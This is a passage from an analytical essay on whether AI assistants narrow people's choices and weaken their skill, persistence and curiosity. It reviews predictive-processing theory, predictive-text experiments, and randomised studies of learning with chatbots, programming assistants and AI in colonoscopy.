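Friston answers that surprise depends on the observer's model, meaning everything that evolution and experience have led it to expect. Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to sitting in a dark, silent room at noon, while a cave animal's model assigns it 1/2. The surprise is then 10 bits for the person and 1 bit for the animal. Friston and colleagues compare the room to an empty football ground. A fan who arrives a day early for a match sees and hears almost nothing there, but she is surprised until she realises her mistake.

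Christopher Thornton, the information theorist, objects that a theory this flexible can fit almost any behaviour. He imagines robots that film football matches and reduce their surprise, each assigning probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third avoids plain colours and moves away until it finds a tartan flag, and a fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

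Friston replies that evolution, or whoever designs the robots, would keep only the ones whose models suited their surroundings. Even if that is true, someone would still have to find out what those models contain. We therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether people would be content with an assistant that made their lives predictable.

### Clark's three traps

Avoiding a dark room takes very little curiosity, since someone could leave it and then eat the same lunch and take the same walk every day for life. A later article, *A nice surprise?* (Clark, 2017), divides the puzzle into three traps that a brain built to reduce prediction error might fall into.

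The first worry is that a creature might find a quiet corner and starve there. Clark answers that brains predict the state of the body, including blood sugar and temperature, as well as the world, and give more weight to the errors that matter for survival. A person in a dark room soon gets hungry, and the darkness doesn't make the hunger easier to ignore.

Minimising prediction errors need not lead a well-fed creature to choose the dullest surroundings available, because exploring reduces errors in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues express this mathematically in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimises its expected errors over a long period has to value information, so it will accept more surprise now to have less later. Clark also cites an experiment in which babies of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from very predictable or very unpredictable events.

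The remaining problem is that such creatures would explore only for a later benefit, like the hotel guest who tries a new dish to improve his later dinners. People also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which critics of the theory say bring no such benefit. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these activities in detail.

Giving the brain a different goal, such as learning progress, might not avoid this trap. Clark argues that any goal defined purely in terms of information can go wrong in some surroundings. Someone who wanted only to keep improving could spend her life in a dark room, solving simple puzzles on a screen, each just hard enough for her to improve. Unlike Peer with his table legs, she would always be learning something, but her life would still be very narrow. This is a reason not to treat learning progress as a complete measure of a good life.

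Clark thinks people mostly avoid predictable surroundings because they keep changing the culture they share. A pianist learns to predict the melodies of one tradition, and then other musicians change it. Art, science and games also give people new things they can't yet predict, so people "continually move the goalposts" for their own learning.

If Clark is right, much of what keeps people curious is outside their heads. An assistant that fitted a woman's surroundings to what she already expected could make her less exploratory without changing her brain. Clark's article is about brains and culture, so applying it to assistants is an extrapolation.

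*Cultivating creativity* (Constant, Friston and Clark, 2024) tested part of the idea in simulations. A hundred agents started in the middle of a 100-by-100 grid, saw only the squares next to them, and had 100 moves in which to reach the edge and collect rewards. When the rewards stayed in place, 99% of the agents walked in a straight line. When the rewards moved after every step, the variety of the agents' movements rose from almost nothing to 34% of the maximum. They also took 63 moves on average to finish instead of 50, and collected 2.4 rewards instead of 3.0.

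So a changing world can make even agents that minimise surprise less predictable and somewhat less successful. But Constant and colleagues measured novelty by the entropy of the agents' movements, so an agent that wandered aimlessly would score well without discovering anything.

### What an assistant does with a prediction

Friston's point that surprise depends on the observer also answers half of the worry about assistants, because what an assistant can predict about a person may still be a discovery for that person. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a man will love a song he has never heard. If he does, the assistant's surprise is only 0.15 bits, but the song is as new to him as if he had found it in a record shop.

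Whether a person with predictable habits loses anything depends on how the assistant uses its predictions. Suppose a man plays music every evening while he cooks, and on nine evenings out of ten he chooses the same singer. An assistant that always predicts that singer is right 90% of the time.

If the assistant doesn't show him its predictions, his evenings are the same as they would have been without it. He has the same music to choose from, thinks as much about what to play, and still surprises himself now and then.

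The assistant might instead put the singer at the top of the screen. All the other music is still available, but on some evenings he will play what he sees first. Suppose he does this on half the evenings when he would otherwise have chosen something else. The assistant's accuracy then rises from 90% to 95% because he plays the singer more often, although it understands him no better. A developer who looked only at accuracy would count this as an improvement.

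Finally, the assistant might start the music as he walks into the kitchen. If he never bothers to change it, he hears the singer every night.

| What the assistant does | Evenings with the singer | Entropy per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts silently | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Offers the singer first | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Starts the singer | 100% | 0 bits |

Even in the last row he hasn't lost any options, because he can still walk over and play something else. He is as well off as before by a measure such as empowerment, which counts the futures a person could bring about. He also loses little deliberation on most evenings, since he was choosing the singer out of habit. Almost all of the loss comes on the tenth evening, when he would have thought about what to play and perhaps heard something new.

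A better assistant might foresee the tenth evening too, and play the record he would have picked. He would hear the same music as he did before he had an assistant, including the surprising choices, but he would no longer decide what to listen to. Agency, as defined earlier, includes forming goals as well as getting what one wants. He may have formed some of his goals by looking, perhaps wanting to hear a record only after he noticed it on the shelf. If the music has already started, he never forms that desire, even though he hears the record he would have chosen.

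### Friends predict us too

A natural reply is that predictability does not reduce freedom. An old friend could probably predict the singer as well as the assistant does. The friend could also predict that he would return a lost wallet, because he is honest, and nobody thinks being predictable in this way makes him less free to keep it. If predictability reduced freedom, honest people would be less free than people who decided by tossing a coin.

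This seems right about predictions he is never told. But an assistant can keep a prediction from him and still pass it to someone else. A shop that knows he will buy a record at any price can charge him more for it. The harm then comes from what the shop does, and it would be the same if his friend had tipped off the shopkeeper.

The reply is weaker when the assistant offers its prediction. Friends also do this when they ask "The usual?" at a bar, and he can easily say no. The assistant differs mainly in scale, because it can make the offer at every choice he faces, while a friend makes it occasionally and may notice him hesitate. He can refuse each offer, but he may still end up with different habits from those he would have formed alone, and it would take experiments to find out how different.

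A person may choose freely even when the choice is predictable, but this hardly applies when an assistant acts on the prediction, because the person never makes the choice. A friend who orders the fish for someone before they get to the restaurant is being kind if it happens once, but doing it every time would be overbearing, even if the person always wanted the fish.

That doesn't make every such action a loss. A thermostat that warms the house before he wakes up acts on a prediction, and few people would rather get up in the cold and turn on the heat themselves. If he told the assistant to play the usual unless he says otherwise, he made one decision in place of many, like the woman who hired an accountant. The problem is when the assistant makes choices that he cares about and never agreed to hand over.

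### What suggestions do to writing

Researchers have studied suggestions most closely in writing, where they can count the words. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to use their phones to write captions for 12 photographs. For four captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four, it showed them only when the program's confidence was high, which the researchers expected to be about half the time. For the rest, it showed none.

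The researchers called a word predictable if the program would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those people wrote without seeing suggestions.

| Average per caption | Always shown | Shown when confident | Never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words | 8.31 | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| Unpredictable words | 5.55 | 5.83 | 6.69 |
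| Share predictable | 61% | 57% | 55% |

When suggestions were always on screen, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. The number of predictable words didn't reliably increase, so the captions got shorter. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the keyboard sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" among the suggestions, tap it, and leave out "green". In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, the researchers found that people used fewer colour words when suggestions were always visible, which fits this explanation.

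Showing suggestions less often didn't clearly bring back the missing words, because the difference between 5.83 and 5.55 could be chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an assistant will do no harm if it makes suggestions only when its confidence is high.

The writers liked the suggestions. When the researchers asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, with specificity and with speed, the writers chose the one that always made suggestions 206 times, the one that waited until it was confident 101 times, and the one without suggestions 20 times. Even if all 20 votes for the plain keyboard concerned specificity, fewer than one writer in five thought it had helped most with that. The writers also made fewer typing errors with suggestions, so they had good reason to like them.

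This keyboard used a small language model that was trained on captions and had no access to the photographs. Arnold and colleagues warn against assuming that commercial keyboards have the same effect. Today's assistants offer whole phrases and paragraphs, which may influence people more. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) cites earlier work in which people saw single words as predictions of what they would type, but longer phrases as suggestions about what to say.

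More recent experiments have tested whether AI suggestions make different people's writing more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned using human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that the essays written with the tuned model were less diverse. It also reports that Doshi and Hauser gave writers ideas from a model and found that their stories were individually better but more similar to one another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, which found that suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

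People can become more alike without any one of them losing agency. If a model gives a thousand writers the same plot twist, the twist may be new to each of them. One participant in *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021) was pleased to get "words that I hadn't considered", though another complained that the program kept changing "bright yellow" to red. The loss is greater for readers, who meet the same twist a thousand times. If Clark is right that people stay curious because others keep making new things, writers who each gain from suggestions could together leave everyone with less to explore.

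The Indian participants are a clearer case of lost agency, at least if they would have preferred to keep their own style. Measurements of style can't show whether they would have.

Nearly all this evidence concerns assistants that offer suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research on the subject has left people in charge of the writing while AI made suggestions. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about assistants that act on their predictions and leave it to people to object.

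### Worse suggestions

If accurate suggestions narrow what people do, less accurate ones might widen it. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a fictional writer, Alex, who asks for a more engaging introduction and is offered "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three exaggerate, so she stops to ask herself what should be engaging about the introduction. She might not have asked if the suggestions had been better. But Alex is fictional, and a real writer in a hurry might have accepted "an innovative" without asking either.

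A music service could test the idea on real choices. It would assign listeners at random to different versions of its app for several months:

1. The music they are most likely to play comes first.
2. Unfamiliar music that they will probably like comes first.
3. Music that the app picks at random comes first.
4. The music they are most likely to play starts by itself.
5. The app shows only a search box.

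Unfamiliar music and random music need separate versions because "less accurate" can mean either. Random suggestions might drive people away, as static does.

The service would have to define exploring carefully. A listener who plays an unfamiliar song because it was at the top of the screen has heard something new but did not go looking for it. A better measure would be how often people searched for artists the app had never suggested, and whether they kept doing so after the experiment ended.

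The service would also have to find out whether listeners endorsed the result. Asking each group if it was happy wouldn't be enough, because the mere-exposure effect could make any version popular. Instead, the service could have everyone use two of the versions in turn, show them what they had listened to under each, let them choose one to keep, and ask them again after a year. Arnold's writers could look back at their captions when they compared the keyboards, but nobody pointed out which words were missing.

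If people with less accurate suggestions explored more and chose to keep those suggestions, that would be good evidence that accurate suggestions had deprived them of something they valued. If they explored more but switched back at the first opportunity, the extra exploring was probably just a nuisance. If people searched the same amount with every version, the worry about offering predictions would look exaggerated, at least for music.

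The version that starts the music by itself would test whether deciding matters apart from what people decide. Some listeners would hear almost the same songs whether the app played them or only offered them. If those listeners still preferred to press the button, they would be giving up a little convenience in order to choose. The test would work only if the app guessed right nearly every time. Otherwise, listeners might prefer the button just to avoid the app's mistakes.

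## Whether AI help reduces skill and persistence

People who let an app choose their music can go back to choosing it themselves whenever they like. People who let an assistant do their arithmetic or write their programs may find it harder to go back, because they may have forgotten how to do the work, never have learned, or still know how but no longer feel like trying.

Deskilling means forgetting a skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for when a novice never becomes good at one. Losing persistence means giving up sooner than before, whether or not one's skills have changed.

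Never-skilling shows up when learners who had AI help do worse on an unaided test than learners who had none. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test already skilled people before and after they start using AI. To measure persistence, they have to record whether people attempt each problem, because skipped problems and failed attempts both score zero.

Persistence may matter most in the long run. In the 30-task example, someone who lost the help after ten tasks ended up behind only if she stopped learning.

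### Pupils practising maths

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how practising maths with a chatbot affected nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the study's three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, and afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

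The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, during practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the controls and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the controls. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the controls, with no statistically reliable difference.

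The 17% is relative to the controls' marks. If the controls had averaged 60 out of 100, the pupils who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50.

The trial was randomised, so it is good evidence that the plain chatbot caused the lower marks. This looks like never-skilling, since the pupils were still learning the material. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", which got them through the practice problems without teaching them much. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both groups with AI were learning faster than the pupils without it.

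The result for GPT Tutor is encouraging, but the safeguards seem to have prevented a loss without producing a gain. Pupils who used it more than doubled the controls' practice scores, yet did no better in the exam than the controls, who had a textbook. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in using teachers' input and in refusing to give answers, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made the difference.

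### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. A random half could ask a chat assistant for help, and it could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

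The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 17%, but the difference they report, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is about 15%. Either gap is large for such a short session.

People usually do worse when help stops, which by itself shows only that the help was useful, so the comparison with the controls is essential. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after it was gone. Those consultants may have lost nothing, since they couldn't do data science before. By contrast, the programmers who used AI probably knew less about Trio than they would have if they had worked without it.

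Participants who had the AI assistant saved surprisingly little time. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the controls, and the difference could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes on their exchanges with the assistant. But all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in a program. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people in the control group had to fix themselves. If they are right, people who learn programming with AI may miss practice in the skill they need to check AI-written code.

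The researchers then watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
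| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about as much as the programmers who had no AI. But the highest score in the table comes from two people, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone eager to understand Trio would probably ask about concepts and also do well on a quiz about it.

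The researchers paid everyone the same $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. Those conditions favour asking for finished code, so people who knew they would need Trio again might have used the assistant differently. However, many people face the same pressure at work, where their deadlines come before they might need the skill again.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to avoid it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings to make sure the control group wasn't using AI. The same problem can affect other online experiments, since a test of unassisted performance means little if participants secretly use AI.

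### Eleven quarters of homework

These experiments are too short to show what happens as students get used to having AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-term changes in records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem.

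A word problem, such as how much water to add to a salt solution, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graphing problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because students must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. The word problems therefore serve as the treated items, which ChatGPT could affect, and the graphing problems serve as the comparison.

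Suppose word problems and graphing problems both took students ten minutes before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If both later took eight, students might have become quicker or the platform easier to use, and the comparison would show no effect of AI. If word problems later took seven minutes and graphing problems still took ten, something would have changed only for word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues estimated this change with a model in which the effect grows steadily from quarter to quarter. For college students, the logarithm of the time spent on word problems fell by 0.0284 per quarter relative to graphing problems. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, this gives

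relative time = *e*^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73,

so students were spending about 27% less time on word problems than they would have if the two kinds had kept in step. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and the researchers found no change among fifth graders. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so this is the pattern one would expect if AI use were the cause.

Students who spend less time on homework may still learn as much. To see whether they also knew less, the researchers used a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a student may start with. Some students take it at a supervised testing centre and others at home. The test normally adapts to the student, but it picks about one question in thirty at random, and the main analysis used only those.

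In supervised tests, the odds that a student would answer a word problem correctly fell by 25% over the 11 quarters, again relative to graphing problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student with a 60% chance of answering correctly has odds of 1.5. A 25% fall brings the odds to 1.125, or a chance of about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 60% to about 74%.

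The rise at home strongly suggests that students were using AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that it also supports their explanation of the fall under supervision, because they can think of no other cause that would push the two results in opposite directions. But AI could have raised the scores at home while something else, perhaps the disruption of schools during the pandemic, lowered the scores at the testing centres. AI is still the more natural explanation, because the other cause would have had to harm word problems more than graphing problems, and mainly after 2022.

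The supervised result is also imprecise. It rests on 6,698 answers, and the data are compatible with the odds falling by anywhere from 2% to 44%. The homework records and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so they can't link a student's pasted homework to that student's test answers. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Even if AI caused the fall, a single test can't distinguish never-skilling from deskilling. Some students may never have learned to set up a word problem, while others may have learned in high school and then forgotten because a chatbot had been doing it for them.

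The comparison will also get harder to use. AI systems can increasingly read images and operate a web browser, so students may start giving them the graphing problems too. The gap between the two kinds of problem could then shrink even if students were relying on AI more.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The clearest candidate for deskilling is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After doctors at several centres got used to having AI, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than before. They had already been doing the work, so this can't be never-skilling.

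Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things change in the meantime. Suppose a doctor who misses nothing finds growths in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. If half her patients are older, she finds growths in 30% of all patients. If only a quarter are older a year later, she finds them in 25%, even though her skill hasn't changed. Researchers can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded, such as patients' ages. Doctors might also be busier or more tired in the later period.

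Doctors could also be finding fewer growths because they are making less effort, rather than because they have lost skill. A doctor who is used to a program that flags suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is off, even if she can still recognise a growth when she sees one. That would be closer to a loss of persistence, and a reminder to slow down might be enough to reverse it.

In a stronger design, hospitals would adopt the program at different times, in random order. Researchers could then turn it off for some examinations and compare doctors who had been using it with doctors at hospitals that had not yet adopted it. Anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the season, would affect both groups.

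### Skipping fractions

Grace Liu and colleagues measured persistence more directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 3/5 + 1/4. For the first 12 problems, 191 of them had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. GPT-5 already had the solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the panel disappeared and they did the last three alone. The other 163 people had no AI. Everyone could skip a problem by clicking a button, and anyone who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

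On the last three problems, people who had lost access to the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%.

These figures are hard to trust on their own because of whom the researchers left out. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check. They also dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions, but people with GPT-5 could meet that cutoff by copying answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 controls (26%) and only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%), so they compared the better controls with nearly everyone in the AI group.

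If the filter had also removed 26% of the AI group, roughly 44 more people would have been excluded. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the remaining 141 must have solved about 75%, and the gap disappears. If the 44 solved one problem each, the others solved about 64%, which is still ten points below the controls.

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment to avoid this problem. The 667 participants began with three easy problems, before anyone had help. The researchers dropped those who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a panel of worked examples, which they removed before the last three problems so that both groups lost a form of help.

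The gap was much smaller in the second experiment. The people who had lost the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the controls solved 77%. The group that lost the AI skipped 10%, compared with 7% for the controls, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment therefore supports a modest loss in performance but leaves open whether persistence fell, because the data are compatible both with no effect on skipping and with one nearly as large as in the first experiment.

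The third experiment tested reading instead. People read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. After five questions with GPT-5, the AI group answered 76% of the last three questions correctly, compared with 89% for the controls. The AI group also skipped 8% of these questions, compared with 1% for the controls. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The difference in skip rates was statistically reliable, but it may come from a few people. With 85 people in the AI group, 8% is about 20 skipped questions, and the rate fell to 6% when the researchers removed the two worst scorers.

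### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the people in the AI group how they had used GPT-5.

| How people used GPT-5 | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Controls, who had no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among the 61% who had asked for answers. People who had asked for hints did about as well as the controls. People chose which kind of help to ask for, so asking for answers may not have caused the losses.

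The people who ignored GPT-5 worked through the problems without AI, just as the controls did, yet they scored 12 points higher. This is probably because people who were already good at fractions didn't bother with the assistant, since ignoring it could hardly have improved their scores that much. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below the controls, and differences in who chose to ask could explain a gap of that size. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to show who would struggle with harder ones.

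The results for the whole AI group don't have this weakness, because access was random. But the groups also differed in their instructions. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged only the controls to use pen and paper and take their time. The controls in the reading experiment were also advised to take their time. People using pen and paper are more likely to solve a three-step fraction problem, and perhaps less likely to skip it.

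The controls may also have had an advantage on one question. One of the last three problems in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. Most of the controls had either solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, so some of them may have remembered it. People who had copied the answer from GPT-5 were less likely to remember it.

These experiments are weak evidence of deskilling. Liu and colleagues found that people who used GPT-5 for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than at the beginning. But the first problems took one step each, while two of the last three took more, so the lower score doesn't show that anyone had become worse at fractions. The controls' scores hardly changed, perhaps because practice made up for the extra difficulty. The simplest explanation is that people with AI missed about ten minutes of practice.

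### When nothing is at stake

A lack of practice doesn't obviously explain why people would skip problems. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping lowered the scores. In each of the three experiments, extra skipping accounted for about half of the gap in scores, and extra wrong answers accounted for the rest. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was nine points higher than the control group's, and its rate of wrong answers was eight points higher.

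Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people skipped problems. First, people get used to the AI's speed, so after a dozen answers that took a few seconds each, working unaided for two minutes may feel like a long time. Second, people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. The researchers didn't report measuring people's expectations or confidence, so both explanations are guesses.

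If the first is right, asking AI for help could become self-reinforcing, because each answer would make unaided work feel slower and people more likely to ask again. The feedback loop in the enfeeblement argument depends on this step, but an experiment with one session of about 15 minutes can't show whether it happens.

A less worrying explanation is that participants had little incentive to solve the problems. They received a fixed fee of $2.60 or $3.40, and the researchers told them that their pay didn't depend on how many they solved. Liu and colleagues treat this as a strength, because skipping then reflects a choice rather than fear of a wrong answer. But someone who has just watched a computer solve 12 fraction problems may reasonably wonder why she should do three more by hand for no extra pay. She might also be annoyed at losing the AI. We can't infer from either reaction how she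 would behave in an exam or at work.

Students taking the supervised placement tests had more to lose, since a low score can delay a degree and add to its cost. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students at testing centres spent as long on word problems, relative to graphing problems, after ChatGPT's release as before it. If AI had made them quicker to give up on word problems, the average time should have fallen. This evidence is indirect, because students who knew less may have worked more slowly and offset the time saved by those who gave up. But it fits the idea that people skip more when nothing depends on the answer and still persist when something does.

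A simple test would be to pay half the participants for each correct answer on the last three problems. If the difference in skipping disappeared among the paid participants, AI would seem only to have made people less willing to work for free, but if it remained, the result would be more troubling.

### How the studies compare

| Study | People | Period of AI use | Random assignment? | Result without AI |
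|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 adults | Minutes | Yes, but with unequal exclusions | 57% solved, against 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 adults | Minutes | Yes | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Reading | 168 adults | Minutes | Yes | 76% correct, against 89% |
| Maths practice with a plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 pupils across all three groups | Sessions within one semester | Yes | Exam marks 17% lower |
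| Maths practice with a tutor that gave hints | The same experiment | Sessions within one semester | Yes | No reliable difference |
| New programming library | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Yes | Quiz scores 15 to 17 points lower |
| Maths platform | American students taking placement tests | 11 quarters since ChatGPT's release | No | Odds of solving word problems 25% lower |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors at several centres | Months | No | Fewer growths than before |

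The randomised experiments show fairly consistently that people who can get complete answers from AI while learning or practising do worse on a test without it soon afterwards. The experiment with pupils in Turkey deserves the most weight because it was large and the exam covered what they were supposed to be learning. The case for deskilling depends on the study of doctors, who were not randomly assigned, and the case for lost persistence depends on participants who had no reason to persist.

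### Years of use, and recovery

None of these studies shows what happens to people who use AI every day for years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that the effects might not last even a few hours. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which using AI in coursework had a longer-lasting negative effect on undergraduates' performance, so some losses may persist. Over several years the effects could grow, since a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. They could also shrink as people learn when to ask for help.

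Long-term records of behaviour are easier to collect than experimental data but harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the teams for two major international contests, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to those teams. For some of the strongest programmers, an increase in these signs was even associated with better results in contests that forbid AI.

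This could mean that AI helps people who use it to support practice and harms people who use it to avoid practising. The contests would then select the first group, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* proposes. But talented programmers may improve no matter what they do. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so some of the recorded improvement may come from AI assistance rather than from greater skill.

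*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in measurement. Controlled experiments can test whether people are acquiring skills, but only for small numbers of people. Companies that run AI assistants have records from far more people, but those records show what users get done with the assistant, not what they could do alone. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody has the data to show it.

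None of the experiments measured recovery, which would be easier to study. Liu and colleagues ended each fraction experiment after three problems without AI. They could have given everyone another dozen and counted how many it took for the people who had used GPT-5 to catch up with the other group. If they caught up after ten problems, they would have lost about ten problems' worth of practice, a small loss for anyone who still wants to learn. If they kept skipping problems and never caught up, they would be like the person in the 30-task example who no longer learns once the help is gone. Similarly, doctors could work without AI for a few months while researchers checked whether they started finding as many growths as before.

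## Whether instant answers weaken curiosity and learning to learn

A doctor who has lost a skill can usually relearn it if she wants to and knows how. It would be more serious if people who get answers within seconds lost their curiosity or got worse at learning new things.

Loewenstein's account of the information gap is consistent with two opposite predictions. One is that an instant answer closes the gap before the person has explored it. Once the woman with the quiz knew that the answer was the violin, she had no reason to keep thinking about which instruments sound like voices. If this happens with every question, she will get many answers but spend little time being curious.

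The other prediction is that answers open new gaps, as defenders of cheap answers expect. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, describes a model by the psychologist Kou Murayama in which each piece of knowledge has links to a fixed fraction of the others, and a learner picks up the pieces in random order. Suppose there are 100 pieces, each with links to about a tenth of the rest, and every link from a known piece to an unknown one counts as a gap. Someone who knows *k* pieces then has about

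gaps = 0.1 × *k* × (100 − *k*).

That makes 90 gaps for someone who knows 10 pieces, 250 for someone who knows 50, and 90 again for someone who knows 90. So until people know half of a subject, each answer leaves them with more to wonder about.

Real answers vary widely in how many new gaps in knowledge they open, which Monosov calls "generativity". A trivia answer usually closes one gap and opens few others, while a surprising experimental result can start years of research. So the effect of instant answers may depend on which questions people ask, and having instant answers could also change which questions they ask.

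### How cheap answers might change what people ask

Ilya Monosov, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, treats asking a question as a choice. In words, his formula is

value of asking = *ψ* × immediate certainty − *λ* × cost + *τ* × later return − *φ* × value of leaving the question open.

The Greek letters are weights for how much the person cares about each term. Cost includes time and effort. The later return is what the person gains by pursuing the questions the answer raises. Leaving a question open can also have value. A scientist may delay settling a hypothesis to run a more informative experiment, and someone may prefer not to know the result of a genetic test.

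An AI assistant makes it easier to ask a question straight away. Monosov suggests that a long run of quick answers may also change what people value in an answer, because each one is a small reward. He describes two ways this could happen. In "habituation", people get used to quick answers and find effort harder to bear. In "abundance", quick answers take so little effort that people have plenty to spare, and hard questions start to seem less demanding. In both cases, people care more about immediate certainty and less about where an answer might lead.

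Suppose the woman with the quiz can either look up another quiz question or work out why a violin sounds like a voice. Using invented numbers, the table scores the quiz question 5 for immediate certainty, 1 for effort and 1 for later benefit, and the violin question 3, 4 and 6. It leaves out the value of keeping a question open.

| | Weights (*ψ*, *λ*, *τ*) | Quiz question | Violin question |
|---|---|---|---|
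| At first | 1, 1, 1 | 5 − 1 + 1 = 5 | 3 − 4 + 6 = 5 |
| Habituation | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 6 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 5.6 | 3.6 − 4.8 + 4.8 = 3.6 |
| Abundance | 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 6 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 6.3 | 3.6 − 2 + 4.8 = 6.4 |

Habituation makes the quiz question much more attractive than the violin question. Under abundance, the violin question stays slightly ahead, but only because the weight on cost fell by half. If that weight had fallen only to 0.8, the quiz question would have scored higher, 6.0 to 5.2.

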